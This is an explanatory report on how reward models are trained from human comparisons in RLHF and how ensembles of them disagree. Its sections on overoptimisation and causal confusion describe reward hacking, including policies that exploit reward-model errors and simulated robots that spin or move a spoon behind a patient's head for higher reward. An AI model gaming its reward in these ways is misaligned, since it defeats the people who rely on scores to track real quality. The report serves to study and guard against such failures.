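# Reward models trained on the same human feedback: how each departs from human values, and what their disagreement reveals

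## What is a reward model, and why train more than one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like that response. Developers train it on a set of human judgements and then use its scores in place of the humans, because an AI system in training produces far more output than people could grade. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method works on complex tasks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. The same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

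The scores are supposed to track the true objective, which is the score that people's actual values would give a response. Nobody can write the true objective down as a formula or observe it directly, so developers use expressed preferences, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a proxy signal. A reward model trained on that signal is an estimate with errors. A second reward model trained on the same judgements from a different random seed shares some of those errors and has others of its own. The practical question is whether agreement or disagreement among such models can show that an objective is wrong when the right one isn't available for comparison.

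### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because their raters were more consistent when comparing items than when giving each one an absolute score. The raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and needed three to five seconds to answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) worked with text and had people pick the best of four responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with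 one another 72.6% of the time.

To build the reward model, developers start from a base model, which is a language model pretrained on text. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Some reward models have other designs. For example, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes generative reward models, which can write out a critique. This report focuses on the kind that outputs a single number.

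Fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of winning. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, with $r$ for the reward model's score,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, each comparison contributes the loss

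$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the training procedure lowers the average of this quantity over the data.

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of tides, and the half-trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), about 0.69. If the person did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the update pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.31, the probability the model gave to B. If the person preferred B, the loss is 1.17, and the update raises B's score relative to A's with a strength of 0.69. Once the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, the strength falls to about 0.05, and further training on this comparison changes the scores very little.

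The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 6 to both, which gives 7.2 and 6.4, leaves every prediction the same. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A score of 7.2 from one reward model and 1.2 from another may therefore be equivalent, and anyone comparing reward models has to put their scores on one scale first.

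In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. They then tested the models on held-out comparisons of similar summaries. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human on these comparisons.

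### Two ways to use the scores

The language model or agent that produces the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to improve its responses is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged but draws $n$ responses from it, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. An algorithm, most often one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. The usual objective is

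$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before optimisation, $\pi$ the policy after it, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: it takes each response the new policy might give, computes the logarithm of how much likelier that response has become, and averages over the new policy's responses. It is zero if nothing has changed. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

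Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Because it grows slowly, best-of-n stays near its starting point even for large $n$.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact solution of the penalised objective to trace the effects of errors in the reward model. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\lambda = 1$, and 55 times as likely with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.25$. The same happens whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake by the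 reward model, so weakening the penalty magnifies the effect of mistakes exponentially.

### Reward hacking, and an experiment with a known answer

Reward hacking, which many papers call overoptimisation, happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while the true objective stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimised several policies against one reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but harder optimisation made them worse even though the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

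Measuring the effect in detail takes many human judgements, because people must be paid to judge the policy's responses at each stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score at each stage.

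The small model's score went up throughout. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but in both formulas $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-n the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the distance the policy can move before the gold score starts to fall. $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment that ran to $n$ = 60,000.

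Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty, one of the usual defences, had the same effect in their set-up as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

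Gao and colleagues distinguished two mechanisms to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the reward model's score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, picking the highest scorers selects for lucky noise as well as real quality. When quality and noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a response that scores 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and a response that scores 4 has an expected gold score of 2. Noise of this kind therefore slows progress but cannot reverse it. They attributed the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and optimisation then pushes length past the point where it helps anyone.

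Results for single prompts look messier than the averages. One test question, which Gao and colleagues ran with a 12-million-parameter reward model, was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Response kept | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
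| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 picked the right answer, but best-of-100 picked a tornado instead. The last row is also odd, because the gold reward model scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment defines the gold model's scores as the truth, but anyone who knows the riddle can see that the gold model makes mistakes too.

These curves are specific to a set-up with GPT-3-era models. In a larger follow-up from MIT, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They derived a ceiling on the gain in gold score that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's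 KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the policy has used the information in the comparisons, and further optimisation does not raise the ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Their measurements clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or to its square root. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so they could not tell which was right.

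### From values to a score

The gold reward model in these experiments stands in for a person, which hides part of the problem. People's values shape the preferences they state, annotators' answers become recorded labels, and a reward model is trained on those labels. Each step can introduce a difference between what people value and the score the reward model returns.

People's stated preferences can differ from their values because they may have no settled view to report, or may answer differently when the question is asked in another form. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Labels can differ from users' preferences because the person judging is usually not the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors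 to infer what the user had wanted from the prompt alone, and acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. The fitted model can differ from the labels because the data are finite and cover a narrow range of responses, so the network has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues measured only this last gap, and listed the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work.

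Reward models trained on the same comparisons inherit the same gaps between values and labels. They can differ only in what training makes of the labels, and even there they have a good deal in common. A simple notation keeps the two kinds of error apart. Call a set of reward models used together an ensemble, and each model in it a member. With all scores on one scale, the score from member $i$ is

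$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + c(x,y) + u_i(x,y).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true objective, $c$ is the shared error, and $u_i$ is the member-specific error. The split into $c$ and $u_i$ follows *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). If we trained infinitely many members by one recipe, changing only what the recipe leaves to chance, $c$ would be their average error on a response and $u_i$ would be the rest of member $i$'s error. The split therefore depends on the recipe. Errors that come from the base model belong to $c$ if every member starts from the same one, but some of them move into $u_i$ if each member has a separately pretrained base model.

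Suppose a response deserves a score of 1.0, the shared error adds 0.5, and three members have specific errors of +0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Their scores are 2.1, 1.3 and 1.1. The average is 1.5 because the specific errors cancel but the full shared error remains. The disagreement is the spread of the scores around that average.

### Why train several

The earliest use of multiple reward models discussed here was to choose which comparisons to request from human raters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and sent raters the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most, reasoning that the models would learn the most from human answers on those pairs. They called this a crude approximation and reported that on some tasks it did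 worse than picking pairs at random.

A second reward model can also be used to check the results of training a policy against the first. If the policy never trained against the second model, a growing gap between the two models' scores is a warning sign of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a study by Bai and colleagues that split the human comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose at first, but a gap opened as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap may have understated the hacking, because both reward models had base models pretrained on the same data.

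Developers also combine the members' scores into a single score, which they hope will be harder for the policy to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried the average, the lowest score in the ensemble, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much protection such rules give. Taking the lowest score can keep a bad response's reward down as long as one member doesn't overrate it. In the example above, the lowest score is 1.1, much nearer the true 1.0 than the average of 1.5, but only because the third member's own error of −0.4 happens to offset most of the shared error of +0.5. If the members' own errors had been small, all three would have scored the response near 1.5, and any of the combined scores would have been near 1.5 too.

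## How can the same human comparisons produce different reward models?

Taking the lowest of several reward models' scores only makes sense if the scores share a zero point, and comparisons don't give them one. Some differences between reward models are only differences in zero point, which are harmless and disappear once the scores are on one scale. Other differences remain even then, because two models can order every training pair correctly and still rank new responses in opposite orders.

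### Constants that cancel

Adding a constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so each training run can end up with a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median and minimum of several models' scores meaningless. The example below shows why, using invented scores from three models for responses A and B to one prompt.

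| | As trained: A / B | Member 1 plus 5: A / B | Centred: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.30 / −0.30 |
| Member 2 | 4.0 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 4.3 | −0.15 / 0.15 |
| Member 3 | 7.0 / 7.8 | 7.0 / 7.8 | −0.40 / 0.40 |
| Lowest | 1.0 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 4.3 | −0.40 / −0.30 |
| Median | 4.0 / 4.3 | 6.0 / 5.4 | −0.15 / 0.15 |
| Mean | 4.00 / 4.17 | 5.67 / 5.83 | −0.08 / 0.08 |

As trained, member 1 happens to have the smallest constant, so it gives both responses their lowest scores, and taking the minimum favours A. Adding 5 to both of its scores leaves its fit to the comparisons unchanged, but member 2's scores are now the lowest and B wins. The same change switches the median's choice from B to A. Only the mean is unaffected. It favours B by 0.17 in both cases, because the added constant raises both averages equally. The constants also dominate any measure of disagreement.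 The members' original scores for A range from 1 to 7, although no member scores A and B more than 0.8 apart.

Eisenstein and colleagues repair this by adding a small penalty to the loss for each comparison,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2.$$

If we write the two scores as $s + d/2$ and $s - d/2$, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on $d$, and the penalty equals $4\eta s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 0$. Training therefore pulls the scores towards $d/2$ and $-d/2$, as in the last column of the table. Because all members train on the same pairs, they end up with roughly the same zero, halfway between the two responses' scores. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't need the penalty, because each label fixes a score and not just the difference between two scores.

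*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the constants don't change the ideal policy either. Adding $C(x)$ multiplies the factor $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels it. The constants can still make the updates noisier during reinforcement learning.

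### Which ambiguities reach the policy

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even unlimited data from one source usually fits several reward functions, and they call this the source's ambiguity. An application tolerates the ambiguity if all of those reward functions lead to the same result. So comparisons are good enough for training a policy if every reward function that fits them leads to the same policy.

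They applied the test to agents acting step by step in a finite environment and found that comparisons from a judge who makes mistakes can contain more information than comparisons from a perfect judge. A perfect judge's choices reveal only the order of the options, but if a judge errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the choices also reveal how far apart the options are in reward, because mistakes are more common when two options are close. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time, the gap in reward is 0.8, and if they prefer it 83% of the time, the gap is 1.6.

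When outcomes are uncertain, two reward functions can rank them in the same order and still favor different choices. Suppose three outcomes have true values 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5, which is more than getting the middle outcome for certain. A reward function with values 0, 2 and 3 keeps the same order but favors the middle outcome, which it values at 2, over the gamble, which is still worth 1.5. Scale also matters when there is a KL penalty. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so a member with inflated scores pushes the policy further from its starting point than the other members would.

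Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited noisy comparisons determine almost everything about the reward that matters to the policy, as long as the environment stays the same. The comparisons place no constraint on the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If the reward model is then used where very different situations can arise, its scores there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. The theorems assume that human errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that every pair is judged many times, neither of which is true of real datasets. Optimising a language model has an effect much like changing the environment, because the language model produces responses that nobody compared and the reward model has to score them.

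### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem across machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual accuracy test, which uses held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

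A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine that rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but solving the equations shows that 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first setting and under 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started.

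They found the same pattern in real data when they built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another, and each model used a different selection. All the models performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance on other patients varied widely and correlated only weakly with their performance on the British test set (rank correlation 0.135).

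Their theoretical analysis of a shallow but extremely wide neural network describes a situation closer to reward hacking. Two copies of the network with independently drawn random features have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to raise one copy's error, can triple it while barely affecting the other copy. Optimising a policy against one reward model effectively searches for such shifts, which is one reason to hope that a second reward model will score the result lower.

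D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the best-fitting model has to rely on a misleading feature. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions that worried them. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis, any model that fitted those images well would have used it, and retraining with another seed would not have fixed the problem. Structural failures contribute to the shared error $c$. Underspecification can produce member-specific errors $u_i$, but also shared ones, as the following example shows.

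### Quality and length

Suppose a response has only two features, quality $q$ and length $l$, and people care only about quality. A reward model scores each response as $w_q q + w_l l$. In every training pair, the better response is also longer, and it leads by the same number of points on both features. If it leads by one point on each, its score is higher by $w_q + w_l$. All weights that add up to one therefore make the same predictions on the training pairs and have the same loss, and more pairs of this kind cannot distinguish them.

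Now take a pair that breaks the pattern, a poor long answer with $(q,l) = (0,4)$ and a good short one with $(3,2)$.

| Weights on quality and length | Poor long answer | Good short answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | Good |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | Good |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 3.2 | 2.2 | Poor |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 3.6 | 2.1 | Poor |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | Poor |

The members of an ensemble with the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) disagree about this pair, which is a useful warning that the training data didn't determine which answer is better. An ensemble with the weights (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1) fits the data just as well, but every member scores the poor answer higher. Its average score for that answer is 3.6, although the true score is 0. All of the 3.6 is shared error, and the members' scores differ from the average by at most 0.4.

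The ranking switches at $w_q = 0.4$. If training picked each member's $w_q$ at random between 0 and 1, three members would split 72% of the time, all choose the good answer 22% of the time, and all choose the poor one 6% of the time. If the training recipe kept $w_q$ below 0.4, all three would choose the poor answer every time. The data leave the same range of $w_q$ open in both cases, but disagreement depends on how widely the recipe spreads its solutions across that range. One human judgement on the pair in the table would help more than another thousand judgements on pairs where the better answer is longer.

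Length also correlates with preference in real comparisons, though less strongly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the ones people choose. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between score and length for two recent open reward models with 8 billion parameters. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

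### Reward learners that pick the wrong cause

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the real cause of an outcome in training but doesn't produce the outcome. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens in a reward model, and describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

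In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of the problem. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. For each task, they used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and trained a policy against that model. They then compared this policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

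| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one, so weak optimisation cannot explain the failures. In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. This is the same as rewarding a smaller distance while the spoon is in front of the face. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. The reaching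 robot folded its arm and spun, because speed had correlated slightly with reward in training and spinning produced speeds far outside the training range.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was a relevant input, the position difference, used in the wrong way. Noise in the comparisons made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data gave worse policies than others with 98.5%. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%.

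It is less clear whether an ensemble would have exposed these errors. The lopsided examples in the feeding task pushed training towards the signed difference, and retraining with a new seed would use the same examples. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a case where retraining would almost certainly not help. In its simulation, preference depends only on content, but content and length have a common cause. A regression on length and an estimate of content gives length a weight of about 0.53, when the correct weight is zero. The failure is structural because the best fit itself rewards length, so every member of an ensemble built this way would reward padding.

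### What selects among equally good fits

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fairness researchers call it model multiplicity. For example, one model may approve a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model refuses. Several parts of the training process determine which of the possible models it produces.

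**Random seed.** The seed sets the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training examples and, if training uses dropout, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these influences by training pools of 100 classifiers in which only one of the three varied. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer models that met the accuracy standard, but those models disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the data order or dropout pattern tended to produce many accurate models that mostly agreed, so having many accurate models doesn't guarantee much disagreement.

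These were classifiers for tables and images, trained from scratch. If the pattern carries over to reward models, finetune ensembles are at a disadvantage, because their members share one pretrained network and differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Nearly all their weights start out identical, so they lack most of the variation that caused the most disagreement. Seeds still have some effect. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds had similar overall results but varied much more on a test of subtle distinctions.

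**Resampling** trains each member on its own random draw from the comparisons, as with Christiano and colleagues' reward models. If the draw is as large as the original dataset and allows repeats, it has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given comparison. In the length example, suppose the shorter answer is better in only one pair. Roughly a third of the members would train without that pair and have nothing to correct a preference for length. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a related measure, self-consistency, which is how stable a prediction is when the same procedure trains on different samples of equal size. Resampling cannot create variation on a question that none of the comparisons address.

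**Architecture.** *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward model designs trained with the same data, loss and starting language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, using the single-number output layer described earlier. An implicit reward model has no such layer, and its score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained language model to its probability under the original one.

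This small change makes implicit reward models depend more on the exact words, so raising the score of one response can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it. In tests with six language models, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An ensemble with both designs would have some variety that different seeds alone don't provide.

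**Base model.** In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then scored every one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In an earlier pair from a single developer, also trained on the same preferences, the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first. The original language models show the same leaning in the probabilities they assign to these words before any preference training.

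More comparisons narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 removed most of it in these experiments. But when the researchers added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, it still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. One-word answers are an unusual test, although earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. Christian and colleagues also stress that these differences are systematic, unlike those caused by a random seed. The members of an ensemble of ten Llama-based reward models would all share the Llama leaning, so their disagreement would not reveal it.

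Changes to the loss can preserve or weaken what a reward model inherits from its base model. Christian and colleagues examined a published pair of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, whose loss included an extra term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The two still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The extra term is a plausible reason, but the researchers did not isolate its effect.

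### When separately trained models agree

If two models give different predictions for the same case, at least one of them is wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses this fact to correct classifiers. The procedure finds the pair of models that disagree most, collects the cases where they differ in the same direction, and checks held-out labels to see which model does worse there. It then moves that model's predictions towards the labels and the group's average, and repeats. This often reduces disagreement to nearly zero. The labels are essential because disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. The researchers note that the procedure by itself does not correct a bias that all the models share, and they add a separate step that checks each model against labels from similar cases.

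Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, asked when models trained independently on data from the same source will agree without any such correction. Their proofs rest on an identity for two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and their average $\bar f$. With MSE for the mean squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1 - f_2)^2\big] = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

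Suppose the true score is 1.0 and two members give 2.1 and 1.3. Their squared errors are 1.21 and 0.09, and their average of 1.7 has a squared error of 0.49. The right-hand side is 2(1.21 + 0.09 − 0.98) = 0.64, which is the square of the 0.8 difference between the two scores. If both members had given 1.5, both sides would be zero even though each score would be wrong by 0.5, because disagreement measures only the error that averaging would remove.

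Models therefore agree when combining them brings little improvement. Eaton and colleagues prove this for stacking, which trains $k$ models and fits a weighted combination of them. If $R_k$ is the expected error with $k$ models, the expected disagreement between two independently built stacks is at most $4(R_k - R_{2k})$. So if doubling the number of models barely reduces the error, the two stacks must nearly agree. They prove similar bounds for neural networks, which compare the best networks of one size with the best of twice that size.

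Stacks of models can agree without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues imagine a supply of models in which almost all are useless and a perfect one is very rare. If a perfect model appears once in a thousand draws, stacks of ten will nearly always lack one, so they will agree closely with one another but have large errors. The error drops only when stacks grow to around a thousand models, and at that size two stacks may well disagree because one contains a perfect model and the other doesn't.

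Two conditions limit what these results imply for reward models. The proofs cover losses that stay strongly curved, like squared error, but the Bradley-Terry loss flattens when the gap between two scores is large. They also bound disagreement only on average over data like the training data. In the length example, all possible members agree on every training pair, but the bound doesn't limit how much they can disagree about the poor long answer.

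## How is the gap between reward models, or between a model and the true objective, measured?

The measured gap between two reward models depends on which responses the measure covers, and its importance depends on how developers will use the scores. Mistakes in ranking mediocre responses against each other hardly matter to a developer who keeps only the top-scoring response. Comparing two reward models requires only the models and some responses for them to score, while comparing a model with the true objective also requires a stand-in for that objective.

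### Accuracy, rank and regret

Most developers start with accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. Only the order within each pair counts, so adding a constant to the scores or changing their scale doesn't affect accuracy. But the measure needs human labels, and mistakes in those labels limit how high a model can score. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

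A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs it is tested on. The final reward model in that project got 74% of pairs right when the responses came mostly from the model the team started with, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Good responses are harder to tell apart than responses of mixed quality, and optimisation produces more good responses.

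A more serious weakness is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. It can therefore rank two reward models in the opposite order from regret, which is the true value lost by following a reward model instead of the true objective. Suppose ten responses to one prompt have true scores of 0 through 9. Reward model A ranks the worst response first and orders the other nine correctly. Reward model B ranks the top four correctly and reverses the bottom six. Of the 45 possible pairs, A gets 9 wrong and B gets 15 wrong, so A is more accurate. But if each model is used to pick the single best response, the regret is 9 for A and 0 for B.

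| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 80% | 67% |
| Rank correlation with the truth (Spearman) | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Picks the best response of all ten | No | Yes |
| Average regret, best of 2 drawn at random | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Average regret, best of 5 drawn at random | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Regret, best of all 10 | 9 | 0 |

Model A is more accurate but has higher regret at every level of optimisation. The difference grows with the number of responses drawn, because a larger draw is more likely to include the one that A overrates. With all ten available, A's highest-scored response is worth 0, while a random choice would average 4.5.

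The second row of the table is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two lists of ranks and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. B scores higher because the measure squares the distance by which each response is out of place, and A moves one response by nine places. Spearman's correlation can compare two reward models without any labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used it to track agreement during reinforcement learning, computing it at regular intervals from five responses to each prompt. Its weakness is that a swap at the bottom of the list lowers the correlation as much as a swap at the top.

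Two other measures they used consider only each model's top-ranked response. One is how often two reward models choose the same response out of $n$. The other is the score that one model gives to the response the other chose. Suppose A and B both give 9 points to the response they rank first, 8 to the next, and so on. B gives A's top response 5 points, four fewer than its own. A gives B's top response 8 points, only one fewer than its own. These scores show that the models disagree, but they don't show that B is right. No comparison between models can measure the error they share, because that error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

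Regret is closest to what developers care about, but it takes the most work to measure because they have to train a policy on the reward model and then judge its behaviour by the true objective. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes how it can mislead. It can make a good reward function look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad one look good if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, and the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

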